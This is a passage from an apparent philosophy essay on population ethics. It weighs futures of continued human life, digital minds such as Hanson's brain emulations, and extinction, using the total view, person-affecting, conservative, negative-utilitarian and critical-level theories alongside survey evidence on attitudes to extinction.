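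These counts are a poor guide to how much wellbeing there would be. Shiller expects a virtual friend to be active for only about six hours a week. He also checks his totals against the likely supply of computing, and the result depends on how much computing each mind needs. If 0.01 per cent of capacity went to digital minds under his moderate projection for chips, the world in 2050 could run more than two billion minds the size of a small language model, but only about three million the size of a human brain. Replicas of dead people, the category closest to ems, stay rare in his projections. Even if all digital minds were conscious, his median projection for 2050 has fewer of them than the roughly eight billion humans alive today. The case for ranking digital futures highest therefore depends on what happens over much longer periods.

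Over such periods, the total view gives very different scores to the two Earth-bound futures in Newberry's estimates, if digital and human lives are equally good on average. With the digital future set at 1 and extinction without successors at 0, human persistence scores 0.0001 for someone neutral about risk. It would be worth giving up for any gamble with more than a one-in-ten-thousand chance of the digital future, even if every other outcome were extinction.

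All this assumes the lives are good. Bostrom made this point in a 2014 Reddit answer, quoted on a page headed *cosmic endowment*. If one teardrop stood for all the joy in a life, he said, the lives at stake could refill the Earth's oceans every second for a hundred billion billion millennia. He added that "it is really important that we make sure these truly are tears of joy."

### Lives barely worth living

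The total view implies that for any population of people with wonderful lives, some much larger population whose members have lives barely worth living is better. The philosopher Derek Parfit named this the Repugnant Conclusion.

Suppose that 10¹⁴ humans have lives worth 80 units of wellbeing each, and 10¹⁸ ems have lives worth only a hundredth of a unit each. The human total is 8 × 10¹⁵ and the em total is 10¹⁶, which is a quarter larger. Philosophers usually just stipulate such an enormous population, but cheap copying could produce one. Firms in Hanson's economy would keep adding copies as long as it was profitable, however good or bad the copies' lives were. Near-subsistence pay doesn't in itself make a life barely worth living, but nothing about how wages are set would keep em lives much better than that.

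Karnofsky's non-utilitarian prefers to argue from a harsher version of the repugnant conclusion, called the very repugnant conclusion. One world has 10¹⁸ flourishing people. The other has 10¹⁸ people in horrible suffering and a far larger number whose lives are mediocre but worth living. If that larger number is large enough, the world with the suffering is better on the total view. An em civilisation could fit this description if most of its members were mildly content and a small minority were in torment.

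The utilitarian admits that this is strange, but thinks every alternative is strange too. Philosophers have proved impossibility theorems showing that several very plausible beliefs about population can't all be true, so everyone has to give up at least one of them. The total view is at least simple. We may also recoil from the conclusion only because nobody can imagine 10¹⁸ lives, let alone far more. Finally, he asks us to imagine learning that someone sacrificed a great deal a thousand years ago to save our ancestors. Most of us would be glad to exist, and would count our own lives as part of the good that person did.

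The point about imagination has some force. People are bad at feeling the difference between a million and a billion, and that difference is tiny compared with the ones at issue here. But the theorems show only that we must give up some plausible belief, and a person can accept them and still believe that a world of wonderful lives is better. Being glad to exist doesn't settle much either, because the people who would have lived if our ancestors had died might have been just as glad. Karnofsky's non-utilitarian ends by saying that he feels talked into seeing no alternative, and that he doesn't need a complete theory before deciding what to do.

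With a fixed supply of energy, the total view favours whichever minds yield the most wellbeing per watt, and these need not be minds whose lives are barely worth living. Suppose one design produces a life worth 50 units on 20 watts and another a life worth 80 on 25 watts. The second yields 3.2 units per watt against 2.5, so the total view favours fewer, happier minds. Nobody knows whether happiness takes much extra computing. If it takes little, the total view ranks a flourishing digital civilisation highest, and an economy of barely contented brain emulations wastes most of its hardware. The total view would still rank that economy above a smaller world of excellent human lives if the economy's total wellbeing were higher.

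### Ems added to humans and ems instead of humans

Hanson's scenario, like the argument so far, starts by adding digital minds. In his reply to Caplan on Overcoming Bias, he describes a "reasonable hope" that ordinary humans become the retirees of the em world, because ems who share legal and financial systems with humans may be reluctant to rob or kill them. If humans are richer than before and ems have lives worth living, the change resembles the move from World A to World B, and even someone who gives no weight to the ems has a reason to welcome it. Hanson does not guarantee that the arrangement would outlast the em era.

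Replacing humans with ems is harder to defend, because someone has to lose, or at least go without descendants, and the comparison with World B no longer applies. But the swap can still be better on the total view, because humans take up resources. By Newberry's figures, the sunlight that supports one human could run thousands of digital minds. Wherever the two compete and digital lives are about as good as ours, the total is higher without the humans. The gain is a negligible share of what a spacefaring civilisation could achieve, though. The Sun puts out roughly two billion times as much power as reaches the Earth, so reserving all the Earth's sunlight for humans would deprive the digital population of about one two-billionth of the Sun's output. Hanson scored the em future slightly lower without biological humans than with them. Either he gives their survival some value of its own, or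 he thinks they would hardly compete with ems for resources.

In the 2017 paper, Shiller argues directly for replacement. He assumes that we will be able to build minds with every morally relevant trait we have, and that it will be comparatively easy to leave out our cruelty, our unfulfillable desires and our decay with age. He then starts from a principle many people already accept, that we shouldn't benefit ourselves by doing far greater harm to future generations. This holds even when our choice changes who will exist. In those cases, "not harming" future people can only mean not choosing a future with lower wellbeing when one with higher wellbeing is available. Shiller sees no good way to separate that from a duty to choose the better future when it requires a comparatively small sacrifice from us. He adds that if harms to the future counted and benefits didn't, we could hardly adopt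 any major policy, since nearly all of them do some harm.

Shiller argues that human lives are far from the best possible and use land, food and energy that could sustain better ones. He concludes that once we can make artificial creatures whose lives are significantly better, and can do it more efficiently, we should let our species end and give them the resources. He rules out force and suicide. Instead, he imagines each human generation being much smaller than the one before, with the last humans keeping company with their artificial offspring. He claims that replacing ourselves would be the "good and decent thing" to do, but not that anyone would be obliged to take part.

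Shiller answers three objections. Some imperfections do make life richer, but it would be a remarkable coincidence if humans had exactly the right ones, and designers could build in any worth having. Medicine might improve humans instead, but human bodies weren't designed to be easy to fix, and even perfected humans would need a lot of food and space. Humanity also adds to the world's diversity, but artificial creatures could vary far more than humans do. If the species is worth preserving for its own sake, he would allow a token number of humans in small communities, so *Homo sapiens* would not be extinct.

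Shiller's argument depends much more on the quality of artificial lives than on their number, so it is a poor defence of Hanson's scenario, in which ems would inherit human vices and work long hours for low pay. The total view could favour replacing humans with ems because there would be so many of them, but Shiller's principle would do so only if their lives were also much better than ours.

People now alive would also lose more than Shiller allows. Many want grandchildren, or want humanity to go on, and would lose something they care about even if their own lives stayed comfortable. Shiller compares such attachments to biases in favour of one's own race or sex, but people can want human grandchildren without thinking less of anyone else.

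Hanson makes replacement sound less like a loss by describing future artificial minds as our descendants, since we don't call it extinction when one human generation gives way to the next. Danaher's *Why we should create artificial offspring* makes the related argument that creating such beings could add meaning to our own lives. One of his reasons draws on the "collective afterlife", the human-like lives that continue after we die. An em, which carries a particular person's memories, has a strong claim to be a descendant, stronger than that of a mind designed from scratch. But being a descendant doesn't entitle anyone to take everybody else's place. Parents can welcome artificial offspring and still want human children to be born, and Danaher's argument for creating artificial minds gives no reason to stop having human children.

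Shiller allows that sceptics may read his argument as a reductio, taking its unacceptable conclusion as proof that one of its assumptions is false. They could deny that we owe much to future generations, which he considers an extreme position. They could deny that artificial minds are possible, or that we could ever know we had made one. He finds this doubt reasonable but precarious, since a better understanding of minds might remove it. Or they could hold that humanity has an irreplaceable value. He grants that no artificial mind could be natural in the sense of being produced by undirected natural forces, but he thinks it ad hoc to treat that as humanity's chief virtue.

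## The view that human survival cannot be replaced

Someone who thinks humanity is irreplaceable can agree with Shiller that artificial lives could go better than ours and still rank human persistence above every digital future in which humanity ends. People hold this ranking for four different reasons, and two cases show how the reasons differ. In one, ems do the world's work while biological humans live on in comfort. In the other, every human freely chooses to upload, replacing their biological brain with an em of it, and biological humanity ends without any killing.

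### Doubt that ems feel anything

Caplan's argument is the shortest. If ems have no experiences, an em economy without humans is the same as the unfeeling machine economy, and most people would give it a score close to that of extinction without successors. In his review of Hanson's book at Econlib, Caplan complained that Hanson claimed to avoid philosophy of mind but tacitly assumed that ems are just as human as anyone else. Hanson had told readers that he was describing the lives of their descendants. Caplan answered that "descendants" meant the biological humans to him and, he believed, to almost everyone else.

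On this view, unfeeling machines that do all the work and make humans rich are welcome. Caplan ends the review by hoping that the Age of Em comes, though he thinks the scenario "astronomically unlikely". He expects ems to be too docile to threaten anyone. Universal uploading would be a catastrophe because everyone who uploaded would die. They would have expected to wake up in a computer, and consent based on that mistake is worth little.

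But anyone who doubts that ems are conscious, without being certain that they aren't, needs another reason to claim that no number of ems could make up for the loss of humanity. Even if the chance that ems are conscious is one in a billion, an infinite population of them would contain infinitely many conscious minds in expectation.

### The claims of people now alive

On a person-affecting view, one outcome is better than another only if it is better for someone. The prospect of creating 10¹⁸ happy ems would not offset the killing of the eight billion people now alive, even if every em would be conscious, because ems that are never created lose nothing.

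Finneron-Burns (2017), in *What's wrong with human extinction?*, reaches a similar position through contractualism, which judges acts by whether people could reasonably reject the principles that permit them. She considers four reasons extinction might be wrong: it would prevent millions of births, end rational life and civilisation, cause existing people pain or death, and traumatise them. She counts only the last two as reasons. Torres (2025), in *If Artificial Superintelligence Were to Cause Our Extinction*, calls positions "equivalence views" if they hold that extinction is exactly as bad as the way it comes about.

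On a person-affecting view, ems are acceptable as long as living humans end up no worse off, though Caplan's 40 per cent risk of expropriation would give those humans a serious complaint. There is also little objection to voluntary uploading on this view. If people survive the process, they lose nothing they didn't choose to give up, and if it kills them and leaves a copy, their informed consent answers most of the objection. The remaining complaints would come from people who wanted human grandchildren, or who refused to upload and ended up among the last biological humans.

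This therefore gives humanity only narrow protection. The humans of the year 3000 don't exist yet, so they have no more claim to be created than ems do, and a peaceful decline over several generations would hardly count as a loss. The view also stops favouring humans once ems arrive. In the future that Hanson scored at 4.9, biological humans die out a year into the em era. By then any conscious ems are existing people with lives to lose, and they vastly outnumber humans.

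### Humanity as something to preserve

The philosopher G. A. Cohen (2011) gave a reason to care about humanity itself. In *Rescuing conservatism*, he defends a bias towards keeping valuable things that already exist, even when something more valuable could replace them. He argues that we have reason to regret the destruction of anything worth cherishing. Someone who cares only about the amount of value in the world has no such reason if something equally valuable replaces what was lost. Such a person would let a museum paint over a fresco by Fra Angelico if the new picture were slightly better, and so doesn't cherish the fresco.

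Johann Frick applies this thought to our species in *On the survival of humanity* (2017). He argues that humanity has final value (value for its own sake) and that the proper response is to want it to continue. As Mogensen notes, this explains why most people want humanity to continue indefinitely but don't want as many humans as possible alive at any one time. Samuel Scheffler developed a related view in the University of Oxford's *2015 Uehiro Lectures*, where he explored the conservative disposition behind our concern for future generations. According to Fanciullo's *Why prevent human extinction?* (2024), Scheffler also thinks we have reasons, independent of our attachments, to extend the chain of generations in conditions where people can flourish. Fanciullo mentions a third version, from Patrick Kaczmarek and Simon Beard, who say we would wrong people who made grave sacrifices for later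 generations if no later generations came.

None of this counts against ems who live alongside a flourishing humanity. Whether it counts against uploading depends on what is worth preserving. Frick points to humanity's unique intellectual, emotional and ethical capacities, but ems copied from humans would have them too, so an em civilisation might preserve what he values. *‘Humanity’*, a paper on how to define the term, observes that people talk about humanity almost as if it were a corporate entity, separate from its living members. A university can replace all its staff and buildings and remain the same university, and perhaps humanity could replace all its bodies and remain humanity. Cohen's approach is less favourable to uploading because it values the particular thing, which even a perfect copy of the fresco could not replace.

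Even people who survived uploading might become alienated from what they now value. Davies (2017), in *Enhancement and the conservative bias*, compares Cohen with Nicholas Agar. Agar opposes radical enhancement because he thinks it would change our outlook enough to cause this alienation, even if it gave us objectively better things to value. Davies doubts that cognitive enhancement or longer lives would change us as severely as Agar predicts. His doubts carry less weight for an em that experiences a thousand years in the time its old neighbours experience one.

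Mogensen thinks Cohen's conservatism can be placed on a scale of value, although Cohen thought it incompatible with always choosing the best outcome. We can rank whole histories partly by how long the valuable things in them last, in which case human survival adds to a future's score. Nebel, in *Status Quo Bias, Rationality, and Conservatism about Value*, argues that a bias towards what already exists can be fully rational.

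It is harder to show that humanity deserves to be conserved. Cohen wanted to conserve only what is valuable on the whole, and excluded unjust social arrangements even if they had some good in them. Mogensen cites Robert Nozick, who wrote that after the Holocaust the end of humankind would no longer be a special tragedy. Mogensen adds that conservatives should also mourn what humans destroy. A conservative who values species for their own sake would see humanity much as we see a hostile machine intelligence. Over the past 500 years, species of mammals, birds, reptiles and amphibians have gone extinct at least as fast as species did in the five great mass extinctions, and the losses could match those extinctions within three centuries.

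Mogensen also finds a technical problem for people who want humanity's final value to make survival better than extinction, as happy new lives do on the total view. Suppose adding a person is neutral whether the new life would be worth 50 units or 60. Neutral can't mean "exactly as good as not adding them", because 60 is better than 50. It has to mean that neither option is better and they aren't equal either. When two options are related in this way, improving one doesn't always make it better than the other. So adding humanity's final value to a future with more generations may still not make that future better than extinction.

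### Loyalty to one's own kind

Bernard Williams defended favouring humans without claiming that the universe is better for having us in it. In a lecture summary published by the University of Oregon as *The Human Prejudice*, he describes philosophers who call such favouritism a prejudice like racism or sexism, and replies that they are trying to "project human attitudes onto the universe". On his view, it is we who judge who matters, and we do so as humans. Diamond (2018), in *Bernard Williams on the Human Prejudice*, defends the essay against what she sees as misunderstandings.

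Williams imagined benevolent, fair-minded aliens who study us carefully and conclude that things would go better if they removed us. He thought the right question to ask a human who agreed with them was "Whose side are you on?" Hanson's ems could replace the aliens in this story with few other changes.

*Bernard Williams, The “Human Prejudice” (“privilege”)* replies that people who side with other creatures also judge from a human point of view, so they needn't claim to speak for the universe. Racists are loyal to a group too, so if humanism is a form of group loyalty, we have to ask which loyalties are acceptable. One answer is that loyalty to family or country is admirable until it licenses serious harm to outsiders. By that standard, loyalty to humans would justify refusing to give up our existence for ems who don't exist yet, but not mistreating ems who do.

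Loyalty to humanity gives us no reason to object to ems who leave us in peace. It may give us no reason to object to uploading either, because someone whose friends and parents have all uploaded could reasonably regard them as emigrants. Unlike the other grounds, loyalty doesn't depend on which future is better. Ems could be just as loyal to ems, and neither side would be making a mistake. A loyal human could therefore accept Hanson's scores and still fight to keep humanity alive. The philosopher Handfield expects our descendants to face a sharper form of this conflict. He argues that the main reasons to prolong the species come from the attachments and projects of its last few generations, while impartial reasons will probably come to favour a quicker end.

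### What an infinite population could not do

Caplan wrote at Econlib that infinitely many ems "would not mitigate" the disaster of extinction. Taken literally, this leaves open which future is better. A flood that kills a hundred people is no less of a disaster because a thousand healthy babies are born elsewhere that day, and whether the day was good on balance is a separate question. The remark settles the ranking only if Caplan meant that no number of ems could make up for the loss. From someone who thinks ems might well be conscious, that would normally be a claim of lexical priority.

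Suppose we describe each future by two numbers. The first, *h*, is 1 if humanity survives and 0 if it doesn't. The second, *d*, is the total good in digital lives. Lexical priority means we compare futures by *h* and use *d* only to break ties. For gambles, we compare the expected value of *h* first.

Now suppose a policy would bring about a flourishing digital civilisation alongside humanity, with one added chance in a trillion that humanity dies out.

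- Human persistence without ems: *h* = 1.
- The policy: *h* = 1 − 10⁻¹² = 0.999999999999.

Human persistence ranks higher whether the digital civilisation would contain a thousand good lives or 10⁵⁸, even if the risk is only one in a trillion trillion. The policy is better only if the risk is exactly zero, because the two options then tie on *h* and are ranked by *d*. No level of risk makes them equally good, which is how lexical priority violates continuity.

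Some theorists defend lexical rules for catastrophes, which put avoiding catastrophe ahead of any amount of other benefits. *Lay beliefs about the badness, likelihood, and importance of human extinction* (Coleman, Caviola and colleagues, 2026) mentions a "lexical precautionary principle" as one alternative to weighing outcomes by their probabilities. But a one-in-a-trillion chance of killing eight billion people amounts to 0.008 expected deaths, and societies accept much greater risks to life for faster roads.

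Lexical priority for human survival also tends to extend to minor human benefits. Suppose it would be worth accepting that one-in-a-trillion risk of extinction to give everyone alive a slightly more pleasant year. The more pleasant year is then worth at least as much as avoiding the risk, which under lexical priority is worth more than any digital good. So a slightly more pleasant year for humans outweighs relief from torment for 10¹⁸ ems. To avoid this conclusion, a believer in lexical priority would have to reject every human benefit that carried any extra risk of extinction, which would rule out much ordinary technology.

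One can keep Caplan's sentence without these consequences if the value of additional ems levels off. For example, even infinitely many ems might add no more than 2 points to a future, while the loss of humanity subtracts 3. No number of ems would then make up for extinction. But a gamble that added the full 2 points would still be worth taking at any risk to humanity below two in three, and continuity would hold.

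### How large a finite premium has to be

Most people drawn to Caplan's remark could accept giving human survival a large but finite extra value. Hanson's scores already include a small one of 0.1 points, since the em future scores 5 with humans and 4.9 without them. The loss of humanity would have to lower that score by more than 3 points, over thirty times as much, for the em future without humans to rank below human persistence, which scores 2.

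Suppose it costs 4. The em future without humans then scores 1, a full point below human persistence. Yet someone with these values should still accept a considerable risk to humanity for the chance of having both ems and humans. At a 75 per cent risk,

*0.25 × 5 + 0.75 × 1 = 2*,

which is exactly the score of human persistence. In general, if the loss of humanity costs *L* points, the greatest risk worth taking is 3/*L*, or any risk at all if *L* is below 3.

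| Cost of losing humanity, in points | Score of the em future without humans | Greatest risk to humanity worth taking for ems |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 (Hanson) | 4.9 | Any |
| 4 | 1 | 75 per cent |
| 30 | −25 | 10 per cent |
| 300 | −295 | 1 per cent |
| 3 trillion | About −3 trillion | One in a trillion |
| Lexical priority | No number | None |

The negative scores fall outside Caplan's range of 0 to 10, but rescaling would bring them back inside it.

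On the total view, the premium on human survival has to be far larger. If a digital future on Earth holds ten thousand times as much wellbeing as human persistence, the premium has to be worth nearly ten thousand times the wellbeing of all the humans who would ever live. The required premium grows with the digital population, so a fixed premium favors human persistence only up to a certain number of digital minds, unless the value of adding more levels off.

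Another objection to large premiums comes from Fanciullo. He imagines a future in which every human life is just barely not worth living, then improves the lives one at a time until all of them are just barely worth living. If humanity's existence has any value beyond the wellbeing of its members, then at some point in this series survival is better than extinction even though most lives are bad, which Fanciullo finds implausible. This implication may be tolerable if the premium is tiny, but a premium worth thousands of times all human wellbeing would make it better for humanity to continue in universal misery than to die out.

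Defenders can reply that they never valued survival regardless of how well people live. Frick wants humanity to survive in a flourishing state and accepts that very bad lives could defeat the reason to preserve it. The premium could shrink as human lives get worse and disappear when they stop being worth living. Fanciullo would call this condition arbitrary, but people who cherish an orchestra don't usually think it should continue if all its players are wretched. However, this reply doesn't give a reason for making the premium thousands of times larger than the wellbeing it depends on.

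### Hanson's objection about atoms

Hanson took Caplan to be attaching moral importance to oxygen atoms, but most of the case for humanity doesn't depend on what people are made of. If someone proposed replacing a ten-thousand-year-old civilisation of conscious ems with a larger population of happy biological organisms, the living ems would have claims against being killed. Their civilisation would be an existing thing of value, and they could be loyal to one another. The same three reasons that favour keeping humanity would then favour keeping the ems.

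Doubt about consciousness is harder to apply in reverse, but a sceptic may think that experience depends on a physical process in brains that a program only simulates, just as a simulated storm makes nothing wet.

Peter Gerdes raised a better challenge to the view in a comment on Caplan's post at Econlib. He wrote that nobody is horrified by artificial arms and legs, and asked why it should be different to replace brain cells with chips that do the same job and produce the same experiences. If one chip makes no difference, and neither does the next, a person could become entirely artificial without dying, and so could a whole society. Someone who wants to preserve humanity would then have to say what had been lost, and it couldn't be anyone's life, memories, friendships or projects. The view that humanity is irreplaceable is much less convincing when the replacements are ems who used to be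 us than when they are strangers.

### What people say about extinction

Whether ordinary people regard human survival as irreplaceable is partly an empirical question. *The Psychology of Existential Risk* (Schubert, Caviola and Faber, 2019) tested it with a thought experiment adapted from Derek Parfit. Participants ranked three outcomes from best to worst: no catastrophe, a catastrophe that immediately kills 80 per cent of the world's population, and one that kills everyone. Those who ranked them in that order then said whether the difference was greater between the first and second outcomes or between the second and third. People who chose the second and third found extinction "uniquely bad".

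Schubert and colleagues randomly assigned 1,251 British participants to one of five versions. The control group saw the plain outcomes. A second group read about zebras instead of humans, and a third about a catastrophe that sterilised people without killing them. A fourth was reminded to consider the long-term consequences. The fifth was told that, if humanity survived, it would enjoy a very long future better than today in every conceivable way. The researchers then repeated the experiment with 855 Americans, and ran the plain and utopian versions with 196 Oxford students and with 71 people who named reducing existential risk as their most important cause.

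| Version | British public | American public | Oxford students | People focused on existential risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 23% | 19% | 37% | 86% |
| Zebras | 44% | 35% | – | – |
| Sterilisation | 47% | 29% | – | – |
| Long-term reminder | 50% | 39% | – | – |
| Utopian future | 77% | 67% | 77% | 95% |

The figures are the shares of participants who found extinction uniquely bad, among those who gave the expected ranking. The effect of sterilisation in the American sample was not quite statistically significant, but the other differences from the plain version were significant among the public and the students.

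Anyone who gives human survival lexical priority should find the second difference greater, because humanity could recover from 80 per cent deaths. More than three-quarters of the British control group judged the first difference greater. Their answers fit a person-affecting view better, as they seem to have been thinking mainly about the people killed. The strong effect of the utopian version suggests that many people value humanity's survival for the sake of the good lives that would follow. This is a difficulty for Caplan, because it leaves open whether good lives of another kind would do as well. The experiments didn't include digital successors as an option, so the results don't show how people would answer that question.

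Coleman and colleagues did not directly repeat the uniquely bad test in their later work, but they did ask again whether extinction would be bad at all. In the 2019 research, 78 per cent of 183 Americans had said it would. In the later work, 69 and 66 per cent of two American samples and 70 per cent of a Chinese sample said so, and most of the rest called it neither good nor bad.

Coleman and colleagues also asked how likely extinction this century would have to be before preventing it became society's highest priority. The median answer was 30 per cent among Americans and 40 per cent among Chinese participants, well above their median estimates of the actual risk (5 and 15 per cent). When another American sample ranked eight social issues, reducing the risk of extinction came sixth on average, behind healthcare, poverty, education, homelessness, and law and order. Some participants may have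 doubted that governments could do much about the risk. Even so, people who gave human survival lexical priority would not require a 30 per cent risk of extinction before making its prevention the highest priority.

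## Views on which a digital future may be worse than extinction, or not comparable with it

On the total view, every em whose life is worth living, even slightly, makes a future better. On other theories, such lives add no value or make the future worse, and some of these theories rank a crowded digital world below one in which humans die out and nothing replaces them.

Suppose there are a trillion ems, each with a lifetime wellbeing of 1, where a life below 0 is not worth living. A life could reach 1 in at least two ways. A drab life might contain one unit of mild pleasure and no suffering, while a turbulent life might contain 101 units of happiness and 100 of suffering. If we hold the fate of animals fixed, populations of each kind compare with extinction without successors as follows.

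| Theory | A trillion drab lives | A trillion turbulent lives |
|---|---|---|
| Total view | Better, by 1 trillion | Better, by 1 trillion |
| Negative utilitarianism | No worse | Worse, by 100 trillion units of suffering |
| Procreation asymmetry | Neither better nor worse | Neither better nor worse |
| Benatar's view | Neither better nor worse | Worse |
| Critical level of 5 | Worse, by 4 trillion | Worse, by 4 trillion |

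### Giving priority to suffering

According to negative utilitarianism, the outcome with more total suffering is worse, however much happiness it contains. Happiness matters at most when two outcomes contain equal suffering. Mogensen traces the idea to Karl Popper, who wrote that "pain cannot be outweighed by pleasure", though Popper later disowned this reading of his remarks. On this view, a future of drab ems is no worse than extinction, but a future of turbulent ems is worse. So is a flourishing digital civilisation whose members each suffer one minor pain.

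The best-known objection to negative utilitarianism comes from the philosopher J. J. C. Smart, who imagined a weapon that could kill every human instantly and painlessly. Everyone alive will suffer at some point if they go on living, so a negative utilitarian seems bound to think it better to use the weapon. Mogensen replies that this doesn't quite follow, because animals would go on suffering and might suffer more without us. The objection works if the weapon kills every creature that can suffer. He adds that few philosophers now take negative utilitarianism seriously, but many accept a weaker idea behind it, that suffering calls for a response in a way that a mere lack of pleasure does not.

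Giving suffering even slightly more weight than happiness can make a barely worthwhile life count as bad. If each unit of suffering counts for 2 per cent more than a unit of happiness, a turbulent em's life with 101 units of happiness and 100 of suffering is worth 101 − 102 = −1, and a trillion such lives make the world worse. Nobody can measure the right weighting that precisely, so if barely worthwhile em lives contain much happiness and much suffering, it may be impossible to say whether their world is better than an empty one.

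### Good lives that count for nothing

The procreation asymmetry is the view that adding a life not worth living makes the world worse, while adding a life worth living makes it neither better nor worse. The philosopher Nils Holtug, like Karnofsky's utilitarian, argues that anyone who believes this should prefer an empty future to one in which even a few people are miserable.

Mogensen thinks the argument fails because it relies on the assumption that something bad plus something neutral must be bad overall. Three small worlds, adapted from his example, show why someone who accepts the asymmetry should reject that assumption.

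| World | Human | First em | Second em |
|---|---|---|---|
| P | 5 | – | – |
| Q | 5 | 1 | 1 |
| R | 5 | −1 | 5 |

Q only adds lives worth living to P, so by the asymmetry P is not better than Q. R is better than Q, because one em gains four units and the other loses two. If P were better than R, it would also be better than Q, which it is not. So P is not better than R, even though R adds one miserable life and one good life to P. The philosopher John Broome calls this neutrality "greedy", because adding good lives can cancel out something bad. An em civilisation with a miserable minority is therefore not automatically worse than extinction.

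But the same greed can also cancel out a benefit. Suppose an em arrives at 1 and raises the human from 5 to 6. A world with both at 5 would be better, since it is more equal and has a higher total. On this view, though, a world with both at 5 isn't better than the human alone at 5, because it only adds a life worth living. So the world in which the human gains can't be better than the human alone at 5 either. The riches that Hanson expects biological humans to enjoy therefore might not make his em economy better than human persistence.

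The philosopher David Benatar argues that coming into existence harms anyone whose life contains any suffering. He thinks the absence of pain is good even if nobody exists to enjoy it, while the absence of pleasure is bad only if somebody is deprived of it. An emulated mind that nobody creates suffers no pain and is deprived of no pleasure. On this view, creating it has a disadvantage and no compensating advantage, however happy its life. Even if emulated minds never felt hunger or physical pain, an hour of boredom or grief would be enough to make their creation a harm.

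Mogensen answers Benatar by comparing two possible lives. The first has two periods of mild pleasure, worth 1 each, and no suffering. Benatar accepts that such a life is no worse than never existing. The second has a period of bliss worth 5, then a period of mild suffering worth −1. The second life seems better than the first, so it can't be worse than never existing. To avoid this conclusion, Benatar would have to deny that it can ever be better for someone to suffer a little at one time for much greater happiness at another, though people presumably accept trades like this when they visit the dentist.

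### Critical levels

Critical-level theories count a good life in a future's favour only if its wellbeing exceeds a critical level, *c*. A life at wellbeing *w* contributes *w − c*, and the value of a future is the sum of these contributions. If *c* is 0, this is the total view. If *c* is 5, each em at wellbeing 1 contributes −4, whether its life is drab or turbulent.

One attraction of the theory is that it avoids the Repugnant Conclusion, since no number of lives below the critical level can outweigh a population of wonderful ones. Another is that it favours long, unified lives. If the critical level is 5, a single life worth 10 contributes 5, whereas two shorter lives worth 5 each contribute nothing.

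That preference for long lives counts against Hanson's scenario, which contains many short-lived copies that he calls spurs. Suppose that a century of em experience is worth 50 units and that the critical level, subtracted once for each life, is 5. If one em lives through the whole century, the total is 50 − 5 = 45. If about 876,000 spurs live through an hour each, the total is 50 − 5 × 876,000, or roughly −4.4 million. Mogensen concludes that Hanson's future looks like a moral catastrophe on any critical level high enough to avoid the Repugnant Conclusion, though he grants that personal identity becomes fuzzy in this world. The result would be very different if a spur were a brief episode in a longer life rather than a life of its own.

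The economists Charles Blackorby, Walter Bossert and David Donaldson would lower the critical level for species whose members have less integrated lives, down to 0 for creatures that exist only in the present. Spurs wouldn't clearly qualify, since each remembers the whole past of the em it was copied from. Mogensen also objects that species-dependent levels bring back the Repugnant Conclusion, because a large enough population of barely contented ants would be better than any number of flourishing humans.

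A fixed positive critical level has its own unwelcome implication, which philosophers call the Sadistic Conclusion. With *c* at 5, a world of ten billion people in torment at −100 ranks above a world of a trillion mildly happy ems at 1, because the first totals −1.05 trillion and the second −4 trillion. Thornley notes in *Critical Levels, Critical Ranges, and Imprecise Exchange Rates in Population Axiology* that any theory implies something like this if some lives are good for the people who live them but fall below the critical level.

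### A range of critical levels

With a single critical level, a tiny difference in welfare can also determine whether adding lives makes the world better or worse. If the level is 5, adding ems with welfare of 5.01 improves the world and adding ems with welfare of 4.99 makes it worse, though the two lives might differ only by the pain of a hangnail. Some theorists therefore replace the single level with a range. One future is then at least as good as another only if its total is at least as great for every critical level in the range. If each future has the greater total at some level in the range, neither is better and they aren't equally good.

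Suppose a trillion ems, each with a wellbeing of 5, might join ten billion humans, each with a wellbeing of 50. The critical level can be anything from 0 to 10, so each em contributes between 5 (at a critical level of 0) and −5 (at 10).

| Critical level | Humans (trillions) | Ems (trillions) | Total with ems | Total without ems |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5 | 5 | 5.5 | 0.5 |
| 5 | 0.45 | 0 | 0.45 | 0.45 |
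| 10 | 0.4 | −5 | −4.6 | 0.4 |

The future with ems has a higher total than the future without them at every level below 5 and a lower total at every level above 5, so it is neither better nor worse.

The two futures aren't equally good either. If they were, a small improvement to the ems' lives would make the digital future better, and it doesn't. If the ems' wellbeing rises from 5 to 6, they contribute between −4 trillion and 6 trillion, and neither future is better than the other. Adding the ems would make the world better only if their wellbeing reached 10, and worse only if it fell to 0.

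A trillion ems without humans total between −5 trillion and 5 trillion, depending on which level in the range is used, and extinction without successors totals 0. Human persistence is better than extinction at every level in the range, but the em future, with or without humans, is neither better nor worse than human persistence or extinction.

Defenders of critical ranges disagree about what "neither better nor worse" means here. Broome thinks it is indeterminate which critical level is correct. The philosophers Mozaffar Qizilbash and Wlodek Rabinowicz think the two futures are on a par, which is different from being equally good. Blackorby, Bossert and Donaldson, in *Quasi-orderings and population ethics*, describe a rule that gives no ranking whenever the added person's wellbeing lies within the range. They consider incomplete rankings of this kind fully rational.

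Thornley objects that a critical range makes neutrality far too greedy. In the future just described, all the humans flourish and every em has a life worth living. Another possible world contains ten billion people in torment, each at −100. At a critical level of 10, the world of torment totals −1.1 trillion and the future with ems totals −4.6 trillion, so on this view the future with ems is not better than the world of torment.

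In *Population axiology and the possibility of a fourth category of absolute value* (2020), Gustafsson tries to make such results less shocking by denying that lives within the range are good. He calls them "undistinguished", meaning neither good, bad nor neutral for the people who live them. This is plausible for the turbulent ems but much less plausible for the drab ones, whose lives contain a little pleasure and nothing bad. Thornley shows that wherever the range lies, it will include some lives with only good things in them or some with only bad things.

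Thornley traces incomparability to a different source: he thinks that exchange rates between goods and bads are often imprecise. A child may find that eating a hundred peas to get some jelly is neither worth doing nor worth avoiding, and removing one pea may not make it worth doing. The life of an em that works twelve hours a day and then relaxes in a beautiful virtual world might be like this. Thornley's approach also allows two populations of the same size to be incomparable. A critical range does not allow this, because any critical level in the range subtracts the same amount from both populations.

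### What incomparability does to a single scale

Completeness, one of the four conditions on the 0-to-1 scale, fails if any two futures are incomparable. In the worked case, this leaves the em future without a score. If the best feasible future, B, contains the same ten billion humans and trillion ems, all with a wellbeing of 50, human persistence scores about 0.01 at every critical level. The em future scores about 0.11 (5.5/50.5) if the level is 0, and about −0.11 (−4.6/40.4) if the level is 10.

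The standard method is to find a gamble between B and extinction that is exactly as good as the em future, but no such gamble exists here. A gamble with more than an 11 per cent chance of B is better than the em future at every critical level. If the chance is lower, neither is better, even if extinction is certain.

Scoring the em future as a band from −0.11 to 0.11, instead of a single number, loses information. If the ems' welfare is 6 rather than 5, the band runs from about −0.09 to 0.13. The two bands overlap almost entirely, even though the future with happier ems is better at every critical level. Recording the ranking properly requires a separate score for each critical level.

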